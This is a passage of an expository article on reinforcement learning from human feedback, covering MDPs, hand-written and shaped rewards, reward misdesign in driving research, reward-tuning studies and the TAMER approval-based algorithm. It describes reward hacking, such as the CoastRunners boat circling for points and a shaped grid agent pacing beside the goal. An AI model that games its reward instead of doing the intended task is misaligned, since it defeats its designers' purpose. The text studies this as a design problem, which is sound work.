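# Human feedback as a knowledge representation in reinforcement learning: approval signals, ranked behaviour and language instructions

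## Rewards, human feedback and what counts as a knowledge representation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to maximise its total reward. The reward rates the action the agent took but does not show which action would have been best. In most applications, a designer writes the formula or program that computes the reward (a hand-specified reward) before training begins. This is hard to do well for many tasks, even when anyone watching could tell good behaviour from bad. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways for people to tell an agent what to do: approving or disapproving of individual actions, choosing the better of two short clips of its behaviour, or giving it instructions in English.

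Approval signals, ranked behaviour and language instructions each carry knowledge from a person into a learning system. A knowledge representation here is the form in which knowledge from outside the training data reaches the system. The survey *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) lists human feedback as one of eight such forms, alongside equations, logic rules and simulation results.

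### A grid world

An agent moves around a grid of four rows and four columns. It starts in the bottom left cell, and the goal is the top right cell. The cell the agent occupies is the *state*. In every state it has four *actions*: up, down, left and right. A move against the edge of the grid leaves it where it was. The move that brings it into the goal cell earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one attempt at the task. Every other move earns 0. This is a *sparse reward*, one that is zero almost everywhere, and an agent that starts out moving at random may wander for a long time before it receives the reward of 1.

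A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. "Go up until you reach the top edge, then go right" is a policy. So is "pick each of the four moves with probability one quarter". In both cases, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ picks action $a$ in state $s$.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a stretch of behaviour, usually with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

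$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The shortest routes through the grid take six moves, so the only reward arrives on the sixth, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the return is $0.9^5$, about 0.59. A detour of ten moves has a return of $0.9^9$, about 0.39. If $\gamma$ were 1, both routes would have a return of 1 and the agent would gain nothing by taking the shorter one. Discounting also keeps the return finite in tasks that never end. An agent that received a reward of 1 on every step forever would have a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

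The reward in the grid comes with the last move and doesn't show which of the earlier moves helped. Working out which moves helped is the problem of *credit assignment*. Many learning algorithms tackle it by estimating the *value* of each state, which is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. Under a policy that takes a shortest route, the start cell has a value of 0.59 and the cell just below the goal has a value of 1. If the agent starts by bumping into the left edge and then follows the policy, it wastes one move and its return drops to $0.9^6$, about 0.53. The difference of −0.06 is the *advantage* of moving left in the start cell. An action's advantage measures how much better it is than what the policy would do on average in the same state, so a negative advantage means the action is worse.

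### Markov decision processes, with and without a reward

The standard mathematical description of such a task is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has five parts:

- a set of states $S$;
- a set of actions $A$;
- a transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $r(s, a)$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$.

Many authors add a distribution $\rho_0$ over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. In the grid world, $S$ has 16 members and $A$ has four, and the transition function puts all its probability on one cell. On a slippery floor, it might give the intended cell a probability of 0.8 and divide the rest between the cells on either side. The reward function is sparse. Excluding the goal cell, only two of the 60 pairs of a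 cell and a move earn a reward, namely moving up from the cell below the goal and moving right from the cell to the left of the goal.

The textbook by Lambert (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts these parts together in two formulas. A trajectory $\tau$ is one run of states and actions, and its probability is a product:

$$P(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0) \cdot \pi(a_0 \mid s_0) \cdot p(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0) \cdot \pi(a_1 \mid s_1) \cdot p(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1) \cdots$$

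The policy contributes one factor for each action and the environment one for each move to a new state.

The agent's task is then to find the policy with the highest expected return $J(\pi)$, the average return over all possible runs, each weighted by its probability:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_\tau P(\tau)\,\big( r(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2, a_2) + \dots \big)$$

The reward function appears only in the second formula. Removing it leaves a complete account of how the environment responds to actions. This is an *MDP without its reward function*, which researchers often write as $\text{MDP}\setminus R$. An agent in the grid world could still learn that "up" moves it up one cell, but the top right corner would be like any other cell, and no policy would be better than another. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees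 of 70°F. Without the reward, the physics of heating and cooling is unchanged, but there is no target temperature.

Much of the research on human feedback starts from this incomplete problem and asks people to supply what is missing. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) describe the usual setup in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. The agent has no access to the true reward function $r$, so the system learns an estimate $\hat{r}$, called a *reward model*, from human feedback. The agent then looks for the policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of $\hat{r}$. Metz, Lindner and colleagues justify this approach on the grounds that, in many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem. According to Lambert, learning the reward gives the designer more flexibility and more control over the result, but makes the system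 more complicated to build.

Metz and colleagues caution that a "true reward function" may not exist where people judge by taste, and perhaps inconsistently. This is a problem for the approach because the mathematics usually treats human judgements as noisy evidence about a fixed $r$. If people hold no fixed $r$, collecting more judgements will not bring the estimate closer to one.

### Prior knowledge in the survey by von Rueden and colleagues

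The survey that classes human feedback as a knowledge representation covers machine learning in general, with only a small part on reinforcement learning. Fourteen researchers, all at the Fraunhofer Center for Machine Learning in Germany, wrote it to organize a scattered literature on adding knowledge to learning systems. Engineers do this because data are scarce, or because a model trained only on data may break a law of nature or a safety rule. The researchers call this field *informed machine learning*.

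Von Rueden and colleagues define knowledge as "validated information about relations between entities in certain contexts". Validation can be explicit, as in a scientific experiment, or implicit, as when experienced specialists share an intuition. Knowledge is more formal when it is written down, more structured and expressed in stricter language, so a formula is more formal than a paragraph of prose. They argue that a learning system can use knowledge more easily when it is more formal.

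Von Rueden and colleagues define informed machine learning as learning from two sources of information, data and prior knowledge. The earlier version of their survey requires the prior knowledge to be "pre-existent and separated from the data". The May 2021 revision requires it to come from an independent source and to have a formal representation, but still describes it as existing beforehand, independently of the learning algorithm. Both versions also require the engineer to integrate the knowledge explicitly into the learning pipeline.

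The condition excludes the knowledge engineers use when they label examples or choose input features. This knowledge gets entangled with the rest of the pipeline, and the survey counts it as conventional machine learning. A model that learns from simulated data alone does not qualify either, since it has only one source. The survey also leaves out standard active learning, in which an algorithm picks examples and asks a person to label them, because the person's knowledge is used only to produce labels.

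Von Rueden and colleagues sort the remaining methods by the source of the knowledge, how it is represented, and where it enters the pipeline. The source can be scientific knowledge, everyday knowledge of the world, or the knowledge of a group of experts. Knowledge can enter the pipeline in four places. The first two are the training data and the hypothesis set, which is the range of models the learner can choose from (the architecture of a neural network, for instance). The third is the learning algorithm, often through the loss function, which training tries to minimise. The fourth is the final hypothesis, or trained model, which can be checked against the knowledge. The table lists the eight representations with the source and place of integration that von Rueden and colleagues found typical of each.

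| Representation | Example | Typical source | Typical place of integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic equations | $E = mc^2$ | Scientific | Learning algorithm |
| Differential equations | The heat equation | Scientific | Learning algorithm |
| Simulation results | The flow field of a simulated fluid | Scientific | Training data |
| Spatial invariances | A triangle that looks the same after a turn of 120° | World | Hypothesis set |
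| Logic rules | If A and B, then C | World | Hypothesis set |
| Knowledge graphs | "Man wears shirt" as two nodes and a link | World | Hypothesis set |
| Probabilistic relations | A driver's age bears on aversion to risk | Expert | Hypothesis set |
| Human feedback | A brush stroke that corrects an object's outline | Expert | Learning algorithm |

An equation shows the process at its simplest. Suppose that a network $f$ is to predict water temperature in a lake. Water at a greater depth is at least as dense as the water above it, so for depths $d_1 < d_2$ the densities must satisfy $\rho(d_1) \le \rho(d_2)$. The engineer adds a term $L_k$ to the loss, and this term grows whenever the predictions imply that lighter water lies beneath heavier water:

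$$f^* = \arg\min_f \Big( \lambda_l \sum_i L(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda_r R(f) + \lambda_k L_k(f(x_i), x_i) \Big)$$

Here $L$ measures the error against the labels $y_i$, $R$ penalises needlessly complicated models, and the three $\lambda$s are weights. Computing $L_k$ takes no labels, only the inputs and the network's own predictions. The engineer still has to choose $\lambda_k$, which von Rueden and colleagues name as a difficulty of the method. But turning the knowledge into a learning signal (the number or gradient that changes the system) takes little further work, because the inequality already defines a violation. A press of an approval button has no such built-in definition, so somebody has to decide which action it refers to and what number it should stand for.

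### Human feedback among the eight representations

Seven of the eight categories are mathematical or logical forms. Von Rueden and colleagues define the eighth, human feedback, by its channel, as technology that transfers knowledge through a direct interface between user and machine. The knowledge can take almost any form. The interface is typically a keyboard, mouse or touchscreen, less often speech or motion tracking, and in theory it could read brain signals.

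They report that feedback is less formalised than the other types, that it mainly carries expert knowledge, and that it most often enters at the learning algorithm. (In their earlier version, it also drew on world knowledge, such as where one object in a picture ends and the next begins.) The informality is part of the appeal, because people can contribute an intuition without having to explain it. It is also the main difficulty, because intuitions are hard to turn into something a learning system can use. People also respond slowly, and an agent that tries out odd actions on live users may annoy them. One remedy von Rueden and colleagues favour is to learn a reward estimator from records of past feedback. The estimator can then judge any number of cases that no person has seen.

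Another overview, *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021), describes the taxonomy as covering knowledge formalised in equations, simulations, rules and graphs, as well as knowledge that people give "more informally via human feedback". Whether feedback meets a definition that requires knowledge to be prior and formal depends on how each method uses it.

The survey lists three forms of feedback that enter reinforcement learning through the learning algorithm. In the TAMER framework, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, a person's feedback on the agent's actions replaces predefined rewards. Giving feedback on every action is tedious, so in 2017 Christiano and colleagues had people state preferences between sequences of actions, from which the system learns a reward function. Also in 2017, Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa let a person give instructions in natural language and rewarded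 the agent for completing them. The survey treats expert demonstrations separately because they enter through the training data and the hypothesis set.

These forms differ in what they contain as well as in how people give them. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) has compact definitions of two. A rating maps a piece of behaviour $\xi$ to a number,

$$F(\xi) = v, \quad v \in V,$$

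where $V$ may hold just −1 and 1, or a scale from 1 to 10. Approval and disapproval are ratings of the two-valued kind. A comparison takes two segments, short sequences of observations and actions, and yields only an order between them:

$$F(\xi_1, \xi_2) \in \{\succ, \prec, =\}$$

A comparison does not show how much better the preferred segment is, or whether either segment is any good. Researchers often choose comparisons anyway because they assume that people find relative judgements easier than absolute scores. An instruction fits neither definition, since a person can give it before there is any behaviour to judge.

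### What is wanted and how to get it

A person can tell an agent what to achieve or how to achieve it. In the grid world, "reach the top right corner" states the goal, while "go up first" is advice about the route. If someone builds a wall across the left-hand column, that advice becomes useless, but the goal doesn't change. An agent that knows the goal can also find a route its teacher never thought of. Route advice can spare an agent much of the undirected exploration that a sparse reward requires, and even a teacher who couldn't write the goal as a formula can give it. Textbooks reserve the reward for the goal and supply knowledge of the route by other means, such as the agent's initial policy.

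In the grid world, feedback can tell the agent what to achieve or how to achieve it. A trainer who presses the approval button as the agent steps up from the start cell is telling it how to get to the goal. Someone who ranks a six-move run above a ten-move run, when both reach the corner, is asking for a quick arrival and leaving the choice of moves to the agent. An English instruction can do either, since "reach the top right corner" gives the goal and "go up to the edge, then turn right" gives the route.

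Whether feedback serves as a reward or as advice depends on how the learning system uses it, whatever the trainer intended. If training adds up the trainer's approvals as rewards, a button press meant as advice about one step becomes part of the goal.

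## How reward functions are written by hand, and how they go wrong

A hand-specified reward can confuse the goal with the route in the same way. Lunar Lander, a small computer game that researchers use to test learning algorithms, has a typical one. A spacecraft starts at the top of the screen with a random push, and the agent fires its main engine and side engines to bring it down on a pad. Oleg Klimov, who created the game, wrote its reward as a weighted sum of eight features. Klimov's *lunar_lander.py* contains these weights:

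| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Change in distance from the pad | −100 |
| Change in speed | −100 |
| Change in tilt | −100 |
| Change in the number of legs on the ground | +10 |
| Main engine firing (per frame, at full power) | −0.30 |
| Side engine firing (per frame, at full power) | −0.03 |
| Crashing or leaving the screen | −100 |
| Coming to rest | +100 |

The first four features are changes since the previous step. The agent earns points when it moves closer to the pad, slows down, straightens up or puts a leg on the ground, and loses them if it reverses the improvement. The spacecraft starts about 1.4 from the pad in the program's units, so the descent alone earns about 140 points. On the last step, the 100 points lost for a crash or gained for a landing replace all the other terms. The game's current documentation, Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, defines an episode as solved at 200 points.

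Klimov had to choose the weights, which set how much each part of the reward counts relative to the others. The game runs at 50 frames a second, so firing the main engine at full power for one second loses the agent 15 points, more than it gains by putting down a leg. The idea of a good landing doesn't determine that ratio. According to the version history, the second version added the points for leg contact and the third added the penalty for fuel.

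### Sparse metrics, dense substitutes and shaping

A sparse reward of 1 for landing on the pad would match the *true metric*, the measure by which people judge success, but an agent would learn slowly from it. A *dense reward*, which varies from step to step, gives the agent something to learn from straight away. However, the agent will maximise this reward, which is only a substitute for the true metric. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes two extremes: rewards that are easy to optimise but poorly aligned with the designer's intent, and rewards that are well aligned but hard to optimise.

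*Reward shaping* means adding extra reward to make a task easier to learn. Suppose the designer of the grid world adds a bonus of 0.5 for every move that brings the agent closer to the goal. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return of the six-move route rises from 0.59 to 2.93. But consider an agent that has reached a cell next to the goal. Entering the goal earns 1.5 and ends the episode. Stepping away earns nothing, stepping back earns 0.5, and the agent can repeat the two moves forever:

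$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.9^3 \times 0.5 + 0.9^5 \times 0.5 + \dots = \frac{0.45}{1 - 0.81} \approx 2.37$$

The best policy is now to walk up to the goal and never enter it, which has a return of 3.45 from the start cell. A bonus below about 0.27 would have done no harm. A designer who began with 0.2 and raised it to speed up learning would pass that threshold without warning.

The flaw is that the agent gains by approaching the goal but loses nothing by retreating. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) gave the general remedy in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer picks a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, any function that gives each state a number, and adds to the reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$ the term

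$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a run of $T$ moves, the discounted sum of these terms is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big( \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the run never ends, $\gamma^T$ shrinks to zero and the last potential drops out. If the run ends, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero. Either way, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best.

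In the grid world, let $\Phi$ be −0.5 times the number of moves to the goal. The start cell is six moves away and has a potential of −3, so the bonus adds exactly 3 to the return of every run from there. The six-move route has a return of 3.59, while an agent that paces back and forth forever gets 3. Next to the goal, the bonus is now −0.4 for stepping away and 0.55 for stepping back. The agent still gets a signal on every move, as the designer intended.

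Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem to the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives another explanation of why the method is safe. Many algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the return from taking each action in each state. An agent that starts with the potentials in its table makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping reward. The potential therefore acts as an initial estimate that experience can correct.

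Lunar Lander's first four features have this form, with $\gamma = 1$, but they don't meet the condition on final states. The agent gets 100 points for coming to rest anywhere, on the pad or off it. Only the distance term favours the pad, because a lander that stops half a unit away collects 50 points less. The distance term looks like shaping but defines part of the goal, so removing it would change the task.

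An agent that paces in front of the goal is *reward hacking*, which means scoring highly on the reward without doing what its designer wanted. The best-known real case is from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which an agent played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. According to DeepMind (2020), the agent got a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track, which made it optimal to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. OpenAI's researchers, quoted by the Manhattan Institute, report that the boat kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, yet scored more than it could have by finishing the course.

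Newer hand-written rewards can be exploited in similar ways. HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for a humanoid robot, has rewards for walking and crawling. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* includes two scripted policies that earn high scores on these rewards. One hops while facing backwards, and the other rocks in place.

### Eight checks on rewards for driving

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for such faults in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most of them from leading conferences and journals. For ten of these, they tried to reconstruct the whole reward function, usually by writing to the researchers. They then applied eight checks. Failing any of the first four in the table reveals a fault in the reward, while failing any of the others is a warning.

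| What the check looks for | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | 13 of 19 publications clearly used shaping; none of the eight they studied closely separated it from the true reward |
| An order of preference that people would reject | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | None of 9 rewards required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
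| Loopholes that an agent can learn | No disasters, but one car kept to the middle of the track when another line was better |
| Missing attributes | No count; an example would be a reward that ignores passengers' comfort |
| Redundant attributes | No count; an example would be separate penalties for collisions and for repair costs |
| Trial-and-error design | All 8 groups that described their process had used it |
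| Incomplete description of the problem | 9 of 10 publications left out part of it |

The shaping terms included penalties for changing lanes and rewards for staying near the centre of the lane. Good drivers usually keep to their lane and stay near its centre, but they should change lanes to get away from someone who is swerving, and the penalty discourages that.

Knox and colleagues added up the rewards a car would receive on two imagined drives, which requires no training. In one, the car crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it never moves. The crash usually had the higher total. This can happen when the reward for progress over half a trip exceeds the penalty for the collision.

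To measure tolerance of risk, they calculated how often a car could crash before the reward function would rate driving no higher than staying parked. Suppose a completed trip has a return of 10, a crash halfway has −90 and staying parked has 0. If $p$ is the share of trips that succeed, driving and parking are equally good when

$$10p - 90(1 - p) = 0,$$

which gives $p = 0.9$, or nine completed trips for each crash. With trips of 10 km, the reward would approve of any car that drove more than 95 km between crashes. The strictest of the nine published rewards would approve of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17 in the United States. (One of the nine was for a racing game, so real-world safety is the wrong standard for it.)

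One argument for such lenient rewards is that an agent that can't yet drive will crash often, and under a heavy penalty it may learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues reply that the right penalty for learning depends on how well the agent currently drives, whereas the definition of the task shouldn't change as the agent improves. They suggest setting the true penalty first, then starting training with a smaller one and raising it gradually.

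Knox and colleagues make a similar objection to trial and error. A designer who writes a reward, trains an agent, dislikes the result and adjusts the reward's weights is changing the problem to suit one attempt at a solution. The finished reward may work only with the algorithm the designer used while tuning it. In 2021, they knew of no research on whether this happens.

### Experts in a grid world

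*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners. Of these, 22 had used trial and error on their latest reward function, and seven had watched an agent exploit a loophole in it. The paper's experiments use a task called Hungry Thirsty, in which an agent lives for 200 steps in a small walled grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty, and a meal relieves its hunger for a single step. After a drink, it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. The true measure of performance is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

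A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues generated 5,196 such functions, leaving out those that obviously rewarded drinking above eating. They trained Q-learning agents on each, then changed one setting of the algorithm and trained again. If a reward function that works well with one setting also works well with others, the ranking of the functions should stay much the same.

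They compared the rankings with *Kendall's tau*, which is the number of pairs of items that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings −1 and unrelated ones about 0. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, which means that, leaving ties aside, the two rankings agreed on which of two rewards was better about 54% of the time, barely above chance. One reward function kept the agent fed for about 94,000 of its 400,000 training steps at a discount factor of 0.8, but for only about 13,000 at 0.99. The other changes of setting gave tau values between 0.04 and 0.12.

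Part of this disagreement has little to do with learning. Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best under the same dense reward, and many of the 5,196 functions may have specified the wrong task. A second test avoids most of these problems. Booth and colleagues trained four algorithms on each of 107 expert-written reward functions, all of them correct at least in easy layouts of the grid. Tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. For two of the algorithms, the best of the 107 was the true metric itself, with no shaping.

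The experts were 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, with a bonus of $10 for the ten best agents. Any of the algorithms on offer could learn from the true metric, so nobody needed to shape the reward, yet 97% did. When food and water lay in opposite corners, 53% of the submitted rewards had an optimal policy that scored below the best possible policy on the true metric. Overfitting was common too. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in easy layouts, 15 had earlier written a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

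The participants talked aloud as they worked, and their remarks suggest a cause. Most of them (83%) chose numbers by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that the agent would add the numbers up. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. This ranks the states reasonably, but as a reward function it makes drinking forever the best policy. If the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance in the smaller grid, eating earns the agent 0.7 more per step than standing at the water, and thirst returns after about ten steps. A meal therefore gains roughly 7, which is less than the 9 the agent loses by walking back hungry and thirsty.

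Booth and colleagues note that Knox and Stone had found the same short-sighted habit in non-experts who gave feedback to an agent. A person who scores single steps, whether with a button or a formula, does not supply what the algorithm maximises. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers only one artificial task. But most real designers have a harder job, because the task was small, with an explicit goal and only four numbers in the reward.

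### Tuning against an expert's preferences

One way to help designers is to test a reward before training on it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score for this purpose, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. Somebody who knows the task looks at pairs of runs and says which run in each pair is better. The reward function ranks the same pairs by their returns. The coefficient measures the agreement with tau-b, a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

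$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs for which the reward's ordering matches the person's, and $Q$ is the number for which it is reversed. $X_0$ counts pairs that are tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that are tied only for the person. With 15 pairs, no ties and 12 matches, the score is $(12 - 3)/15 = 0.6$. The score depends only on the order of the returns. Adding a potential-based shaping term therefore leaves it unchanged for runs that begin in the same state, provided the last potential drops out.

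In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the score on Lunar Lander. Eleven practitioners, all with advanced degrees, tuned the eight weights to match the preferences of an expert, who was one of the researchers. The expert had judged 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of them. After every change of weights, all the participants saw the new return of each clip, and six also saw the alignment score. The researchers then trained agents on each person's final weights and measured how often the spacecraft landed on the pad.

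The average success rate was 0.63 with the score and 0.20 without it. People who had the score also reported a mental workload about 30% lower. They did only slightly less work, adjusting the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 in the other group.

Results varied widely within each group, which is not visible in the averages. Among the five people without the score, one produced a reward that succeeded 99% of the time and the other four produced rewards that never succeeded. One of the four put a positive weight on crashing. A second success in that group would have raised its average to about 0.4. In the group with the score, three rewards worked almost perfectly, one succeeded 60% of the time, one 17% and one never. The difference between the groups has a p-value of 0.042 on a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement, and a two-sided test would roughly double it. A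 sample of eleven people and one expert is enough to justify a larger study but too small to establish how much the score helps.

The individual results also raise a doubt about the alignment score, because a reward can rank finished clips well and still be hard to learn from. An agent trained on a reward that scored 0.68 for agreement with the expert never landed on the pad, while one trained on a reward that scored 0.62 always did. The participant whose reward led to success 17% of the time had given a weight of 1,000 to a safe landing and zero to everything else, and that sparse reward scored 0.73.

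Since tuning by hand remained slow, Muslimani and colleagues also had a program learn the weights. Tau-b is no use for this directly, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the order of every pair as it was, and so gives no hint of which way to move. Their substitute, *Soft-TAC*, replaces the count of agreements with a smooth curve:

$$\text{Soft-TAC} = \text{average of } \; y \cdot \tanh\big( \alpha\,(G_1 - G_2) \big)$$

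Here $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the returns of the two runs under the learned reward. The label $y$ is 1 if the person preferred the first run and −1 if they preferred the second, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the curve rises. The tanh function flattens out as it approaches −1 and 1, so a pair whose label strongly contradicts the learned reward has almost no effect on the weights. This protects the reward against mistaken labels, but correct labels also lose their influence if the reward starts out badly wrong. Under the more common cross-entropy loss, which Christiano and colleagues used, pairs that contradict the learned reward still have a strong effect on the weights.

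On Lunar Lander, agents trained on the Soft-TAC reward landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for cross-entropy, a difference that could easily be chance. With Klimov's original weights, they landed on it every time. The hand-written reward also did much better in two simulated robot tasks, Reacher and Hopper. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, however, Soft-TAC cut the average best lap from 276.0 seconds under the default reward to 270.7. It changed only the weight on progress along the track, raising it from 1 to 7. The preferences in that test came from recorded lap times, so no person had to judge them.

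## TAMER (2009): a trainer's approval in place of the reward

For Lunar Lander and Gran Turismo, a designer still wrote the reward formula, and the preferences only set its weights. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, did without the formula. In their framework, TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), a person watches an agent and presses one key to approve of what it has just done or another to disapprove. They wanted people who can't program to be able to teach an agent. They also wanted agents to learn from fewer attempts, because a self-driving car can't learn to avoid barriers by crashing into them hundreds of times.

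### The shaping problem

Knox and Stone call their task the *shaping problem*, after the way animal trainers reward successively better approximations of a trick. (This is different from reward shaping.) An agent passes through a series of states and picks an action in each. A trainer who understands some measure of performance watches and occasionally sends a positive or negative number $h$ that reflects an opinion of the agent's latest actions. The agent never observes the measure, so it must rely on these signals alone to find the policy that scores best on it. The task is an MDP with the reward function removed.

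TAMER assumes that these signals come from a function $H(s, a)$, the trainer's opinion of action $a$ in state $s$. The agent builds an estimate of it, $\hat{H}(s, a)$, by *supervised learning*, which means learning from labelled examples. Each example is a state and an action, and its label is the trainer's signal. The agent then takes the action with the highest prediction:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \hat{H}(s, a)$$

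The estimate of $H$ only has to rank the actions available in each state as the trainer would. In the grid world, that means ranking four moves in each cell. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) report in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* that a model of states alone produced no appreciable learning. With such a model, the trainer's signals would have to rank all the states correctly, and the agent would also have to predict where each action leads.

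### Why the agent ignores future approval

A reinforcement learning agent maximises its return, so it has to estimate future rewards. A TAMER agent considers only the approval it expects for its next action, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.

Knox and Stone's reason is that an attentive trainer has already weighed the long-term effects. A checkers player may disapprove of a move that loses no pieces, knowing it will cause trouble later. In the grid world, a trainer can approve of the first step up immediately, whereas a learning algorithm must trace the eventual reward back to it. *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) therefore compares approval to a Q-value, an estimate of everything that follows from an action, rather than to a reward. An agent that added up future approvals would count the same consequences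 several times.

This makes TAMER hard to classify. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it as reward replacement because the agent maximises predicted approval instead of a task reward. But Knox and Stone wrote that $H$ is not an exact replacement for a reward function, because it already defines a policy. Later researchers interpreted the same key press in other ways. COACH, for instance, treats it as feedback on the agent's current policy.

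The argument for $\gamma = 0$ assumes that trainers look ahead. In Mountain Car, a standard test task, a car starts in a valley and has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. It can't drive straight up, so it must go back and forth to gain momentum. A trainer who disapproved whenever the car moved away from the goal would teach it to stay in the valley, and a TAMER agent has no other information that could correct the mistake.

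### The algorithm step by step

The program begins with an untrained model. It then repeats the following steps for as long as the agent runs:

1. Add up the key presses since the previous time step to get $h$.
2. If $h$ is not zero, subtract the model's prediction for the last action from $h$. The difference is the error.
3. Adjust the model to reduce this error.
4. Observe the new state.
5. Predict the trainer's signal for every available action and select the action with the highest prediction.
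6. Store a numerical description of the state and the selected action for the next update.
7. Take the action and wait for the next time step.

In the published experiments the model is linear. A vector of features $f(s, a)$ describes the state and action, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the features, $\hat{H}(s, a) = w \cdot f(s, a)$. The update in step 3 is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big(h - w \cdot f(s, a)\big)\, f(s, a),$$

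where the step size $\alpha$ sets how far one signal moves the weights. Suppose that every pair of a cell and a move in the grid world has its own feature, that all the weights start at 0 and that $\alpha$ is 0.1. When the trainer approves of "up" in the start cell with $h = 1$, the prediction for that move rises to 0.1. A second approval raises it to 0.19. Each new signal also shrinks the influence of the older ones by a tenth. Knox and Stone wanted this property because they expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved.

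The agent does not update its predictions when the trainer is silent, because the trainer may have looked away or may have stopped giving feedback once the agent performed well enough. If silence counted as a rating of zero, the prediction for an approved move would fall each time the agent repeated the move without feedback. A prediction of 0.8 would fall to about 0.28 after ten such repetitions, and the agent would lose most of what the trainer had taught it.

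Most reinforcement learning agents explore by making some random moves. A TAMER agent always takes the action with the highest prediction, and the trainer's disapproval leads it to try others. If the agent bumps into the left edge and the trainer disapproves, the prediction for "left" drops below zero and the agent tries another move next time. Greedy choice fails when the trainer doesn't know about a good action, since the trainer then has no reason to push the agent away from its current choice.

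TAMER is a small modification of existing algorithms. *Sarsa*, a common reinforcement learning method, keeps estimates $Q(s, a)$ of the return and changes its weights after each step by

$$\alpha\,\big(r + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)\big)\, f(s, a),$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. Putting $h$ in place of the reward $r$ and setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives TAMER's update. In an online supplement, Knox and Stone offer this as a recipe for converting a working Sarsa agent. The remaining changes are to choose greedily, skip the update when $h$ is zero, stop passing credit back to earlier steps and consider a step size of 0.01 or less.

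### Which action a key press refers to

In Tetris, where an action is the placement of a falling piece, the agent acts less than once a second. The trainer can judge one piece while the next is falling, so the program can match each key press to a placement. In Mountain Car, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, so it has taken several more actions by the time the trainer reacts.

TAMER handles the delay by spreading each signal over recent steps. It assumes that the trainer was responding to a single step, and gives each step a *credit* equal to the probability that this was the one. If $f_{\text{delay}}$ is the probability density of the trainer's reaction time, a step that began $b$ seconds before the key press and ended $a$ seconds before it has the credit

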